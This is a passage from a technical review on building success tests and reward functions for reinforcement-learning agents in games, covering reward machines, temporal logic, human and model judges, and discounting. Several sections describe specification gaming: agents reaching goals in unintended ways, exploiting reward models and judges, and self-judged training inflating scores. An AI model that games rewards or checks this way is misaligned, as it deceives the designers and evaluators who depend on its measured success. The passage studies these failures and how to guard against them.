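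Most tasks came from people. The team placed paid participants in random game states and asked them to explore nearby and suggest several tasks that someone could complete from there. It then ran the verification functions over all its recordings of human play and made more tasks by pairing each detected success with a nearby game state. For the question tasks, participants wrote questions and answers about random screenshots.

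The team then kept only tasks that a human could complete within a set time. This removes impossible tasks, where an agent would learn nothing from a sparse reward. It also favours short tasks. A diamond hunt that takes an experienced player 20 minutes would pass only if the limit were at least that long.

SIMA 2 roughly doubled SIMA 1's average success rate in the games used for training. But SIMA 2 also had a different underlying model and new kinds of training data, so this comparison can't show how much the verifiable rewards contributed.

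### Goals about order

Some goals depend on how the agent reached the final state. One example is the instruction "Fetch water, then put out the fire, and never enter the house". One agent fills a bucket at the well, walks round the house and puts out the fire. Another fills the bucket, walks through the house and puts out the fire from the same spot. Their last steps have the same $s$, $a$ and $s'$, so a reward that depends only on those three must be the same for both steps.

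The designer could penalize the agent for going through the door, but the agent could still go through and collect the reward for the fire. Recording the relevant part of the history fixes this, as with the two doors in Abel and colleagues' example.

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, describe a general way to do this. A *reward machine* is a small automaton that runs alongside the simulation. It has a few states of its own, and events in the world move it from one to another. A *labelling function* tells it at every step which events have just occurred. For the fire, the machine needs two working states and two final ones:

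| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u_0$: no water yet | Agent fills the bucket | $u_1$ | 0 |
| $u_0$: no water yet | Fire goes out | Failed | 0 |
| $u_0$: no water yet | Agent enters the house | Failed | 0 |
| $u_1$: water fetched | Fire goes out | Succeeded | 1 |
| $u_1$: water fetched | Agent enters the house | Failed | 0 |

If none of the listed events occurs, the machine stays in its current state and gives no reward. If the agent enters the house at the same step as another event, entering the house takes priority. Reaching either final state ends the episode.

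The machine starts in $u_0$ and stays there while the careful agent walks to the well. Filling the bucket moves the machine to $u_1$, where it stays until the fire goes out and the agent receives a reward of 1. With the other agent, the machine also reaches $u_1$, but the door moves it to the failed state and the episode ends without a reward.

Writing the table forces the designer to settle questions that the sentence left open, such as what happens if the fire burns out before the agent has any water. It can also expose a poorly chosen event. Here, if the event is "the fire goes out", an agent with a full bucket would earn the reward even if rain put out the fire. "The agent pours water on the fire and the fire goes out" would be a better event.

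The policy needs the machine's state as an input, because the right move from the same place may be towards the well in $u_0$ and towards the fire in $u_1$. A table for the thirty-square maze would therefore need 60 rows instead of 30. Once the machine's state is included in the current state, the reward again depends only on the current state, the action and the next state, and ordinary learning algorithms work.

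Because the machine's rules are known, the algorithm can also learn more from each step. Toro Icarte and colleagues compute the reward each step would have earned in every state of the machine, and train on all the results. An agent that wanders from the well to the fire without filling its bucket earns nothing, but it can still learn the route it will need later.

A reward machine has a fixed number of states, so it can't count without limit. It can check whether the agent has spent 60 consecutive steps beside a campfire by using a state for each step, but it can't check whether the agent has planted as many trees as it cut down if the number of trees has no upper limit.

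### When the labels are wrong

A reward machine can get events exactly right when it reads them from the simulator's internal state, but reading them from images is less reliable. *RM-VLM* (Parac and Ardon, 2026) used a language model to write reward machines from instructions and a vision-language model to label events from images. The generated machines behaved exactly like those written by human experts in 114 of 120 runs, but the learning experiments used the experts' machines.

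One set of tasks took place in a simulated 3D room with coloured balls and boxes, which the agents saw in first person. The agents learned from a fixed set of recordings. For comparison, other agents learned from a reward given when the same vision model classified the whole task as complete. The last column shows results with perfect event labels.

| Task | Whole-task judge | Reward machine | Machine with perfect labels |
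|---|---|---|---|
| Red box, then green box, then blue box | 20% | 74% | 75% |
| All six objects, red before blue before green | 25% | 74% | 74% |
| Red ball, then blue, then green, but never a box | 18% | 56% | 58% |
| A ball, then a box, then another ball | 44% | 93% | 93% |

Agents trained with the reward machine did far better on every task, but the labels may not be the only reason. These agents also received shaping rewards for progress through the machine and observed its state, while the others had to rely on a network with memory. Perfect labels made almost no difference here, so the remaining failures, including the many on the "never a box" task, must have other causes.

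Labels mattered more in a robot simulation. When the task was to close a drawer and a window and then lock both, success was 53% with the vision model's labels and 97% with perfect ones. The model was bad at telling when the drawer and window were closed.

One false label can ruin an attempt, because the machine carries the error forward. If a detector wrongly reports "in the house" at 2% of steps, the chance of at least one false alarm in 50 steps is $1 - 0.98^{50}$, or about 64%. Parac and Ardon therefore keep a probability for each machine state instead of committing to one. When they flipped 2% of the labels in a grid world, agents succeeded on a task with a forbidden object 85% of the time with this method and 70% without it.

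### Temporal logic

Linear temporal logic is a compact language for goals like these. It combines statements about the current state with operators for time: $\mathsf{X}$ for "at the next step", $\mathsf{F}$ for "eventually", $\mathsf{G}$ for "always" and $\mathsf{U}$ for "until". If $w$ means that the agent fills the bucket, $e$ that the fire goes out and $h$ that the agent is in the house, the instruction becomes

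$$\mathsf{F}(w \land \mathsf{F}\,e) \land \mathsf{G}\,\neg h$$

In words, the agent eventually fills the bucket, the fire eventually goes out after that, and the agent is never in the house. For episodes that end, temporal logic adds only convenience, because reward machines can express everything that temporal logic over finite sequences can (*Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, 2025). Signal temporal logic, a related language, handles continuous measurements and explicit time intervals. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) combines it with reward machines.

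A formal language also lets designers give a trained agent new goals. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that receives a formula as a sequence of subgoals, as part of its input, and can attempt tasks it never saw in training. Such methods have improved quickly. On one group of four formulas in a simulated navigation task, the method in *One Subgoal at a Time* (2025) succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 9% for DeepLTL, an earlier method.

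Standard temporal logic, though, describes behaviour that goes on forever. The formula above bans the agent from the house for all time, while the reward machine stops checking once the fire is out. This difference affects what can be learned. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves a limit on when an algorithm can guarantee, after a finite amount of practice in an unknown environment, that its policy is probably close to the best. The guarantee is possible only for formulas whose truth is settled within a fixed number of steps, and "eventually" and "always" set no such limit.

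Their proof starts from two possible worlds. In the first, action A leads to the goal with a small probability $p$ at each step, and action B leads to a dead end with the same probability. Otherwise nothing happens. In the second, A and B are swapped. An agent that knows which world it is in can always choose the right action and is certain to reach the goal eventually.

An agent that doesn't know has to see at least one of these rare events before it can do better than guess. In $N$ steps of practice, the chance of seeing one is at most $1 - (1 - p)^N$. If $p$ is one in a hundred million, the chance in a million steps is at most about 1%. More practice would help at this value of $p$, but for any fixed amount of practice, a small enough $p$ makes the chance negligible.

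Giving each episode a deadline avoids the impossibility result. If the agent has only 1,000 steps to reach the goal, even the right action succeeds about once in 100,000 attempts, so choosing the wrong one barely lowers its chance of success. The amount of practice needed may still be impractical. Yang and colleagues also list ways to keep a goal with no deadline, such as assuming more about the environment or accepting a weaker guarantee that may turn out to be worthless.

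### Letting the world set the task

Albrecht and colleagues avoided writing a separate test for each task. Avalon has 20 tasks, including climbing, hunting, building a bridge and opening doors, and the reward is the same for all of them. The agent has an energy level. In training, its reward at each step is

$$R = \Delta E - c_{\text{time}} - c_{\text{move}}$$

where $\Delta E$ is the change in energy and the other two terms are small penalties for time and movement. Most food adds 1 to the energy level, while falls and predators reduce it. The time penalty is 0.0001 per frame. The reward can change at every step, but it is positive only when the agent eats, so Albrecht and colleagues call it effectively sparse. An episode ends when the agent runs out of energy or time, or shortly after it has eaten all the food.

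The world determines what the agent has to learn. For the climbing task, the program that generates the world puts food only where the agent must climb to reach it, and for the bridge task, it puts a chasm in the way. It can also place one ring of obstacles inside another, so the agent has to get past both in order and nobody has to write a reward machine.

This moves the work from the reward to the world generator, which can also have errors. One of the 1,000 worlds first generated for evaluation was impossible. In other worlds, agents may reach the food in a way the designer didn't expect. Some learned to open doors by jumping while holding the latch, instead of lifting it by hand. That is fine if the goal is food, but not if the designer wanted the agent to use doors normally.

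The fixed reward didn't make learning easy. After 50 million steps, one algorithm scored 0.001 on the simplest task and zero on the rest, on a scale where random play scores 0 and the average human scores 1. When the worlds started easy and became harder as the agent succeeded, the same algorithm averaged 0.203 over all 20 tasks, but only 0.027 on the four that combined several skills.

Avalon's approach needs full control of the world and a goal that the agent must achieve to reach its food. That rules out most commercial games, and it is hard to see how food could reward an agent for building a house that matches its village.

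### A checklist for a written test

- List the facts that the program reads, then look for a state that satisfies all of them without being the goal, like the upside-down Lego brick.
- Run the test on recordings of people succeeding and narrowly failing, and on an agent that acts at random. If the random agent often passes, the test is probably too loose.
- Have people attempt the task from the agent's starting states, and use their times to set the limit.
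- Decide how long success must last and how much the agent may do afterwards.
- If an event is forbidden, end the attempt without a reward when it happens.
- If the order of events matters, write a reward machine, include what happens when events come in the wrong order, and let the policy observe the machine's state.
- Measure each event detector's error rate over a whole episode, not just on single images.
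- Give different instructions from the same starting state, so that an agent can't pass by guessing the task from the scene.

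## Human and model judges for goals no program can check

A program can check whether an agent has emptied a bucket of water, but not whether the resulting waterfall would make a good photograph. For a goal like that, a person has to judge success, or a model has to predict what a person would decide.

### BASALT's tasks and judges

BASALT, the Minecraft competition that included the village house, consisted of such goals. Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021), in *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, described four tasks in a paragraph of English each:

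- Find a cave, starting on a plain.
- Make a waterfall in the mountains and take a scenic picture of it. (Minecraft has no camera, so throwing a snowball counted as taking the picture.)
- Build an animal pen beside a village house and lure in a pair of animals that could breed.
- Build a house in the style of the village without damaging the village.

The tasks came with recordings of people doing them, but no reward function. Shah and colleagues argue that a reward function is only evidence of what the designer wants, and may be wrong, but a learning algorithm treats it as the definition of correct behaviour in every possible situation.

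To score the agents, human judges watched videos of two agents attempting the same task and chose the better one. A rating system called TrueSkill, which works much like chess ratings, turned these choices into a score for each agent. The organisers rescaled the scores so that each task had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then averaged them over the four tasks. These are some of the 2022 results from Milani and colleagues:

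| Agent | Cave | Waterfall | Animal pen | House | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert 2 | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 | 2.43 |
| Human expert 1 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 | 2.17 |
| GoUp (first place) | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 | 0.73 |
| UniTeam (second place) | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Organisers' imitation baseline | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 | −0.32 |
| KAIROS (preference learning) | −0.35 | −0.32 | −0.41 | −0.36 | −0.36 |
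| KABasalt (preference learning) | −0.57 | −0.23 | −0.41 | −0.31 | −0.38 |
| Random actions | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 | −1.35 |

No entry came close to the humans. The winning team wrote much of its agent by hand. For the animal pen, one network moved the agent around, two others detected animals and places for a fence, and a script decided when to run each part. The two teams that tried to learn from human preferences did slightly worse than plain imitation. This is weak evidence against their approach, because the rules allowed finalists at most 10 hours of human feedback and four days of training on one graphics card. One of the two teams, KABasalt, had also spent much of its effort on getting incompatible software to work together.

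The judges' other answers can reveal failures that a single verdict hides. According to *BEDD*, GoUp's agent came fairly close to the humans in how often it made a waterfall, but it struggled on every other criterion, including the location and the photograph. *BEDD* also recommends checking that an agent acting at random scores badly on every question except the one about which player did the least harm. An agent that builds nothing rarely damages a village, so avoiding harm isn't enough to show success.

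Judges can also fail to see any difference. In 2021 they called 80% of comparisons a draw, compared with 27% to 44% in 2022, depending on the task. The agents had improved, but the organisers had also switched from a small group of contractors to a larger pool of online workers, so the organisers couldn't tell which change had reduced the draws.

People spent 273 hours producing the 3,049 comparisons from 2022, or more than five minutes on each, including the extra questions. At five minutes each, judging the 1.3 million training episodes of Baker and colleagues' Minecraft agent would take more than 100,000 hours. People can therefore judge a competition this way, but they are too slow to supply every reward in training.

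### Learning a reward from comparisons

The usual solution is a *reward model*, a neural network that learns from a limited number of human judgements and then scores as many episodes as training requires. When the judgements are comparisons, the standard method assumes that a person prefers attempt $A$ to attempt $B$ with a probability that depends on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(\hat r(A) - \hat r(B)), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

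Here $\hat r$ is the score from the reward model. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the network to make the choices that people actually made as probable as possible, which means minimising

$$L = -\sum \log \sigma(\hat r(\tau_w) - \hat r(\tau_l))$$

where $\tau_w$ is the attempt the person preferred and $\tau_l$ is the other one. A comparison adds 0.31 to this total if the preferred attempt is ahead by 1, and 1.31 if it is behind by 1.

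The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change its result. A sparse reward needs a threshold for success, and comparisons alone cannot establish one, because even when both villages in a comparison are ruined, one is still judged better. To set the threshold, the designer also needs attempts that people have labelled as successes or failures.

*Aligning Agents like Large Language Models* (Jelley, Cao and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to Bleeding Edge, an online team game. The agent had to cross a small island and reach a particular one of three launch pads, which takes about 10 seconds. After learning to imitate 9,875 hours of human play, it reached one of the pads in 56% of attempts. Imitating 300 selected recordings raised this to 89%, but the agent still went to all three pads.

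The reward model learned to give higher scores to attempts that reached the chosen pad. When it started from the agent's own network, which had already learned to interpret the game's images, about 100 comparisons were enough for it to predict more than 90% of preferences correctly on new attempts. Jelley and colleagues estimate that a person could make those comparisons in less than an hour. The agent then practised for 9,600 episodes, about a day of play, and received one reward from the model at the end of each.

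With this training, the agent learned to go to the left pad consistently, but after a day it reached the right pad in only about 40% of the episodes where that was the goal. Before this training, almost none of its successful trips to the right pad had started on the right, so in half of the episodes it had hardly any success to learn from. The researchers solved this by first having the agent imitate the 20% of its recorded attempts that the reward model ranked highest.

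A program, not a person, made these comparisons. It ranked the attempts by which pad the agent reached and how quickly, and could have supplied the reward directly. The experiment shows that the method works when the preferences are perfectly consistent. Judgements about whether a house suits a village would be noisier, and learning from them would probably take many more comparisons.

### Marking progress and drawing curves

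Whole episodes are hard to compare when they have little in common. In the Playhouse, the simulated house that SIMA 2 also trained in, a person gives the agent instructions for five minutes, and the rooms, objects and conversation differ from episode to episode. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) therefore asked people to watch one recording at a time and mark the moments when the agent made progress or went backwards. If the instruction was to put a tissue roll on the bathtub, picking up the roll would get a positive mark and dropping it on the floor a negative one. The raters made 5.1 million marks on about 365,000 episodes.

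A positive mark between two moments counts as a preference for the later one, so the formula for comparisons still applies. The model learns a utility $U_t$ for everything that has happened up to step $t$, and the agent's reward is the change in utility:

$$r_t = U_{t+1} - U_t$$

This reward has the same form as the safe shaping reward of Ng, Harada and Russell with a discount factor of 1, except that it is the agent's entire reward during practice. An agent that keeps picking up the roll and dropping it therefore gains nothing, unless the model wrongly assigns a higher utility to episodes with more pick-ups.

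The agent first learned by imitating people, then practised with this reward while continuing to imitate them. On instructions to put one object next to another, it succeeded about twice as often as an agent trained by imitation alone. In live tests, where people gave the instructions and judged the results, it succeeded 89% of the time, or 93% of the human rate. Abramson and colleagues also trained agents on programmed rewards for six scripted tasks. These agents did well on those tasks, but people rated them poorly in 162 situations from free play. For training an agent to follow ordinary speech, a slightly inaccurate reward that covered many requests was more useful than exact rewards for six tasks.

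Marking progress is particularly weak for long-term goals because raters tend to judge what they can see at the moment, and the model weights every mark equally. Abramson and colleagues warn that an agent may avoid an action that people have often marked as a step backwards, even when it is the only way to reach the goal. For example, knocking out a wall to make a house larger could look like damage to a rater who sees only that minute. Judging longer stretches of play would help but would also make the feedback sparser.

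In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) asked people to draw the reward. Their agent had a first-person view of an arena with three apples, one of them behind a gate, and in one version it could fall off the edge. They wanted to train an agent without letting it fall hundreds of times.

First, 20 people explored the arena for a total of 160 hours while trying to avoid the edge. The researchers used the recordings to train a world model, a learned simulator that generates video of what would happen after any series of actions. People watched clips from this simulator and used a mouse to draw a curve between −1 and 1, high near an apple and negative near the edge. The researchers then trained the reward model on 700 of these curves, which took 10 hours to draw. The last 200 were for clips generated by searching for the highest and lowest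 predicted rewards, so that people could correct the reward model where an agent would be most likely to exploit it.

The finished agent ate two of the three apples on average. Its training involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than ordinary reinforcement learning, depending on the size of the arena, and all the falls in its training were mistakes by the human explorers. An ordinary agent that learned from the true reward ate all three apples, but even in the best case it fell more than 900 times before it learned to avoid the edge.

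The curves had the fault that Marklund and colleagues later analysed. They rewarded the agent for being near an apple, so the best policy would have been to walk up to one and stay there. Rahtz and colleagues fixed this by programming a bonus of 100 that the agent received whenever the predicted reward was high and then suddenly dropped, which meant the agent had eaten the apple.

They also tried a sparse version in which people only labelled moments as good, unsafe or neutral. The resulting agent barely managed to eat one apple. Only about 10 of the first 500 clips showed an apple being eaten, so the reward model had very few examples of success. A learned success test has to be trained on successes, which is a problem when people are building it precisely because the agent almost never succeeds.

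### Using a model that has already learned from the internet

A model trained on captioned pictures or videos has some information about what success looks like. In *MINEDOJO*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained such a model, MineCLIP, on 640,000 short clips from YouTube videos of Minecraft, each paired with what the narrator was saying. One network turns the clip into a list of numbers, and another does the same for the text. Training makes the two lists similar when the clip and text belong together and dissimilar otherwise. When an agent is given the instruction "milk a cow", its reward depends on how similar the list for that instruction is to the list for the agent's last 16 frames.

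The researchers tested MineCLIP on eight tasks that a program could also check. They added its reward to the sparse reward for success and compared the results with those from a hand-written dense reward and from the sparse reward alone. The table shows success rates.

| Task | MineCLIP and sparse | Hand-written dense | Sparse only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk a cow | 64.5% | 62.8% | 0.0% |
| Hunt a cow | 83.5% | 48.3% | 0.3% |
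| Shear a sheep | 12.1% | 52.3% | 0.0% |
| Hunt a sheep | 8.1% | 41.9% | 0.3% |
| Fight a spider | 80.5% | 87.5% | 47.8% |
| Fight a zombie | 47.3% | 49.8% | 8.8% |
| Fight a pigman | 1.6% | 13.6% | 0.0% |
| Fight an enderman | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

MineCLIP clearly worked better than the sparse reward alone. Fan and colleagues call it comparable to the hand-written rewards because a statistical test found no significant difference. But the test covered only eight tasks, and results varied greatly between training runs, so the test could easily have missed a real difference. On the two sheep tasks, agents trained with the hand-written reward succeeded more than four times as often.

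For four "creative" tasks, including finding an ocean and laying a carpet, MineCLIP supplied the only reward and also judged the final results. To test its judgments, people collected 100 successful and 100 failed attempts at each task. MineCLIP's F1 score, which combines the share of attempts it passed that were successful with the share of successful attempts that it passed, was at least 97 out of 100 on every task. CLIP, a similar model not trained specifically on Minecraft, scored 49 for finding a portal and 54 for laying a carpet, both below the 67 that a judge would score by passing every attempt.

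*MINEDOJO* gives "build an epic modern house with two floors and a swimming pool" as an example of a task that is hard to evaluate automatically. The creative tasks in the experiments were much simpler, involving things like an ocean or a carpet that are easy to recognise in less than a second of video. These results are little evidence of how well the same method would judge a large building.

Similarity can also serve as a reward without any training on the game. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the similarity between CLIP's representations of the current scene and a short text prompt. This makes a dense reward. Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, turned similarity into a sparse reward by comparing the goal with other possible goals. If $s(o, l)$ is the similarity between image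 $o$ and text $l$, the goal's share is

$$p = \frac{e^{s(o,l)/\tau}}{\sum_{l'} e^{s(o,l')/\tau}}$$

where the sum includes the goal and the alternatives, and $\tau$ sets how sharply the formula separates them. The agent receives a reward of 1, and the episode ends, when $p$ exceeds a threshold $\beta$.

Suppose the goal is "lift the cup", the alternatives are lifting a book and lifting a ball, and an image's similarities to the three are 0.30, 0.26 and 0.24. With $\tau = 0.01$, the cup's share is 98%. With $\tau = 0.1$, it is only 45%, so the same image would fail a threshold of 0.5. The shares always add up to 1, even if the agent hasn't lifted anything, so an image that slightly resembles one goal can still pass. A false pass also ends the episode, so the agent can't go on to reach the goal.

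Baumli and colleagues trained agents to find, lift and place objects in the Playhouse, and to open apps on a simulated phone. The true reward, which they used only to measure the results, rose along with the judged reward but stayed below it. Within their training budget, they saw no case where the true reward fell while the judged one kept rising. Larger models, up to 1.4 billion parameters, were better judges and led to better agents. On the phone, goals worded as descriptions of the finished state, such as "Screenshot of [TASK] on Android", worked better than "Open [TASK]", probably because CLIP had learned from captions, which usually describe what is in a picture.

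### SIMA 2's Gemini judge

For evaluation tasks that no program could check, the SIMA Team had five people rate each video independently, because raters sometimes disagree. If each rater were right 90% of the time and their mistakes were unrelated, the majority would be right about 99% of the time. But several raters are likely to make the same mistake about an ambiguous video, so the real improvement is probably smaller.

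*SIMA 2* then tests whether the agent can improve in a new game without human demonstrations. One Gemini model, the *task setter*, looks at the current situation and proposes a task the agent can probably do. The agent attempts it, and another Gemini model scores a video of the attempt from 0 to 100, using a rubric that covers whether the agent completed the task and avoided unnecessary actions. A score of 50 or more counts as success. The agent then trains on its scored attempts, and the cycle repeats. The task setter can also use the agent's results to choose more tasks that practise its weak skills.

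The team developed the rubric by adjusting the judge's prompt until its scores matched human preferences between pairs of attempts in a small dataset. The match is good evidence that the judge ranks attempts roughly as people do. It is weaker evidence that people would set the threshold for success at 50, because the better of two attempts may still be a failure.

The first experiment used ASKA, a Viking survival game that was not part of SIMA 2's earlier training. The team left out the task setter and used a fixed set of tasks, such as gathering berries, putting out a campfire and opening a particular menu. At first, the agent scored above 50 on less than a quarter of the tasks. After several rounds, it scored above 50 on all of them, and its average score was higher than that of people who had played the game for several hours.

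But the same kind of judge provided both the training reward and the scores that showed this improvement. If Gemini tends to pass a certain kind of failed attempt, training makes those attempts more common and the reported score rises. The comparison with people has a similar problem, because only the agent had trained with this judge. The report gives no error rate for the judge, so readers can't tell how much of the improvement was real.

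A second experiment in ASKA provides better evidence, because whether the agent built a shelter doesn't depend on Gemini's judgment. The task setter chose tasks that would help the agent progress through the game, including gathering, crafting and building. People then gave the trained agent instructions and watched how far it got. It built a shelter within an hour, getting much further than SIMA 2 had without this practice.

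The team also used Genie 3, a model that turns a text description or an image into a world the agent can explore. These worlds have no inventory or list of object positions that a program could read, so a judge that works from video is especially useful. The agent practised in urban scenes, with tasks such as finding a lollipop in a candy store. Its scores, again given by the Gemini judge, rose on nearly all of these tasks, often by 25 points or more. They also rose on most tasks in natural scenes where it had not practised.

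### When real successes are rare

Even a fairly accurate judge can give most of its rewards to failures. Suppose that 1 episode in 1,000 succeeds, and that the judge passes 90% of successes and 1% of failures. In 100,000 episodes there are 100 successes, of which 90 pass, and 99,900 failures, of which 999 pass. So only 90 of the 1,089 rewarded episodes, about 8%, are real successes. In general, if $q$ is the true success rate, $a$ the share of successes that pass and $b$ the share of failures that pass, the share of rewards that are correct is

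$$\frac{qa}{qa + (1 - q)b}$$

With the same judge, this share depends heavily on how often the agent succeeds:

| True success rate | Rewarded episodes that are real successes |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% |
| 1 in 100 | 48% |
| 1 in 10 | 91% |
| 1 in 2 | 99% |

A test on equal numbers of successes and failures can therefore be misleading. For the version of MineCLIP that judged the agents, the lowest F1 score was 97.4. A judge could get that score by passing 97.4% of successes and 2.6% of failures. If only 1 episode in 1,000 succeeded, fewer than 4% of its passes would be correct. The problem is much smaller for short tasks that the agent can already do sometimes, which may be one reason SIMA 2's training worked. As with the event detectors for reward machines, the error rates must be for whole episodes, not single frames.

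The effect on learning depends on which failures the judge passes. If its errors are spread evenly, a successful attempt earns 0.9 on average and any kind of failure earns 0.01. Learning is slow and noisy, but it still favours success. All 999 false passes could instead come from one behaviour that the judge always passes, such as standing in front of an old house in the village. That behaviour earns 1, more than a real success earns on average, and the agent comes across it ten times as often. Training will then teach the agent to stand in front of old houses. The judge is equally accurate in both cases, so measuring accuracy alone is not enough.

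### Thresholds, second judges and human audits

The most direct remedy is a stricter threshold. If the judge then passed only 60% of successes and 0.05% of failures, about 55% of rewards would be correct instead of 8%. But a third of the successes that used to receive a reward would no longer do so, and successes were already rare. As a rule of thumb, the share of failures that pass should be well below the agent's success rate. At a success rate of 1 in 1,000, a judge that passes 90% of successes must pass fewer than 0.09% of failures for most of its rewards to be correct.

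A stricter threshold also doesn't help when the judge is confidently wrong about a behaviour. The old house may score higher than any house the agent builds.

A second judge can help more if it makes different mistakes. Suppose it has the same error rates as the first and an episode has to pass both. If their errors are independent, 81% of successes and 0.01% of failures pass, and 89% of rewards are correct. But if half of the failures that pass the first judge also pass the second, only 14% of rewards are correct. Asking the same model twice, or with a slightly different prompt, is likely to be closer to the second case. A judge with different information is better. For the village house, a program could check that the agent has placed enough blocks, while a model compares pictures of the village before and after.

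People can then check a sample of the episodes that passed. In the example above, a reviewer who watched 100 of them would find about 8 successes, enough to show that something was badly wrong. In 100 episodes chosen at random, the same reviewer would expect to see one false pass and probably no successes. Reviewing passes also shows whether the mistakes have something in common, such as the old house.

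This won't show how many successes the judge misses. In the example, 10 of the 98,911 rejected episodes were successes, so a random sample would almost certainly contain none. The designer can measure the miss rate by giving the judge recordings of people who completed the task, though an agent's successes may look different from a person's.

The audit has to continue throughout training, because the agent's behaviour changes. Abramson and colleagues point out that a reward model is useful only for judging behaviour similar to what people have already rated, so they expect to collect more ratings as the agent learns. They tested this over two rounds with instructions to build towers, using about 120,000 episodes in all, and the agent improved each time. Searching for the clips with the highest predicted reward, as in the apple experiment, can uncover some of the judge's mistakes before the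 agent finds them.

For the final evaluation, the designer should use people or a test that played no part in training. The 89% success rate in the Playhouse is more convincing than the scores for the fixed tasks in ASKA because the people who gave the instructions also judged whether the agent had followed them.

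## Setting the horizon and checking that the reward can be found

Even with a perfectly accurate success test, an agent may learn nothing because it never reaches the goal during training. If it does reach the goal, discounting may reduce the reward to almost nothing for the first actions of the episode, or the learning algorithm may need thousands of successes to connect the reward with those actions. A designer can estimate the size of each problem before training starts.

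### The chance of finding the reward

Suppose an agent must make 20 choices in a row to reach a reward, and only one of four actions is right each time. An agent that acts at random gets them all right with probability $(1/4)^{20}$, or about once in 1.1 trillion episodes. In the 1.3 million episodes that Baker and colleagues used in Minecraft, it would have about one chance in a million of ever reaching the reward.

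Until the first success, every episode has the same return. *An Overview of Environmental Features that Impact Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Catacora Ocana, Capobianco and Nardi, 2023) describes the expected return as flat from the agent's point of view, so the algorithm has no gradient to follow. Common exploration methods, such as occasionally taking a random action, don't help because they amount to choosing uniformly among the actions. Knowing the exact gradient would not help much either. *MADE* (2021) describes a chain of states where the agent earns a reward only if it takes the same action every time. Even with exact gradients, a standard gradient method can need exponentially many updates to solve it.

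Researchers call such tasks combination locks. In the version in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), one wrong action ends the attempt. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023), Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan proved that with $A$ actions and $T$ steps, there is always some environment in which an algorithm has to try about half of the $A^T$ possible action sequences to have an even chance of finding the best policy. If a lock has few states, an agent that keeps a record can open it more easily by returning to the furthest point it has reached and trying a new action there. This opens the 20-step lock in at most 80 attempts. Exploration bonuses are meant to encourage this kind of search in worlds with far too many states to list.

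Random play can sometimes find a distant reward, depending mostly on how far a wrong move sets the agent back. In a straight corridor with the exit 20 squares away, one of the four moves takes the agent forward, one takes it back, and two run into the walls. A random agent gets out after 840 moves on average, because most mistakes only waste time. *Curious Explorer* (2021) uses a harsher chain, where one action leads forward and the other three lead back. A random agent would need about 10 billion moves to cover the same 20 steps.

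A neural network can also make a task easier by generalising. In a chain where the correct action is always "right", the network soon predicts that going right is best everywhere and suddenly solves the whole chain, according to *The Potential of the Return Distribution for Exploration in RL* (2018). If the correct action varies at random from state to state, the network has no such rule to learn, and the task is exponentially hard again.

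Laidlaw and colleagues measured how often random play is informative. They mapped every state of 155 environments taken from Atari games, Procgen games and small grid worlds, with time limits of 10 to 200 steps. In 104 of them, an agent could act optimally by always choosing the action with the highest average return if all later actions were random. PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, found an optimal policy within 5 million steps in 80 of those 104 environments, but in only 15 of the other 51. A designer therefore needn't assume that random play will be uninformative in a game with a short time limit, but these results provide little evidence about a task of 24,000 steps.

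Pitis, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Entropy Gain Exploration for Long Horizon Multi-goal Reinforcement Learning*, show that a task gets harder to learn as the goal gets further away. They trained a simulated robot to lift a box to a target height using hindsight relabelling, which treats a place the agent actually reached as if it had been the goal, so that it can learn from failed attempts. With higher targets, the agent could no longer learn the task in a reasonable time, because it learns from relabelling about places it has reached, and a high target was too far from any of them.

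### How far ahead the discount factor reaches

An agent that finds the reward may still barely value it at the start of the episode. The usual measure of how far ahead an agent looks is the *effective horizon*, which is the sum of the weights on all future steps:

$$1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - \gamma}$$

Murphy gives another way to think of it: the agent acts as if every step had a probability of $1 - \gamma$ of being the last. (Laidlaw and colleagues use the same term for something else, roughly how many steps an algorithm must search ahead before random play becomes informative.)

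This table applies the formula to a Minecraft agent that takes 20 actions a second. The last column shows how much of a reward remains after discounting when it is 24,000 steps away, about the number of steps needed to get a diamond.

| Discount factor | Effective horizon | Playing time | Share of the reward left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 5 seconds | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰⁵ |
| 0.997 | 333 steps | 17 seconds | 5 × 10⁻³² |
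| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 50 seconds | 4 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 steps | 8 minutes | 0.09 |
| 0.99997 | 33,333 steps | 28 minutes | 0.49 |

A reward at the effective horizon still keeps about 37% of its value, so the horizon isn't a sharp limit. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines it as the distance beyond which only a chosen fraction $\varepsilon$ of the total weight remains, which is $\log_\gamma \varepsilon$ rounded up. For $\gamma = 0.997$ and a fraction of 1%, that is 1,533 steps, still far fewer than it takes to get a diamond. Hafner and colleagues used $\gamma = 0.997$ in Minecraft, but they also rewarded nearer goals.

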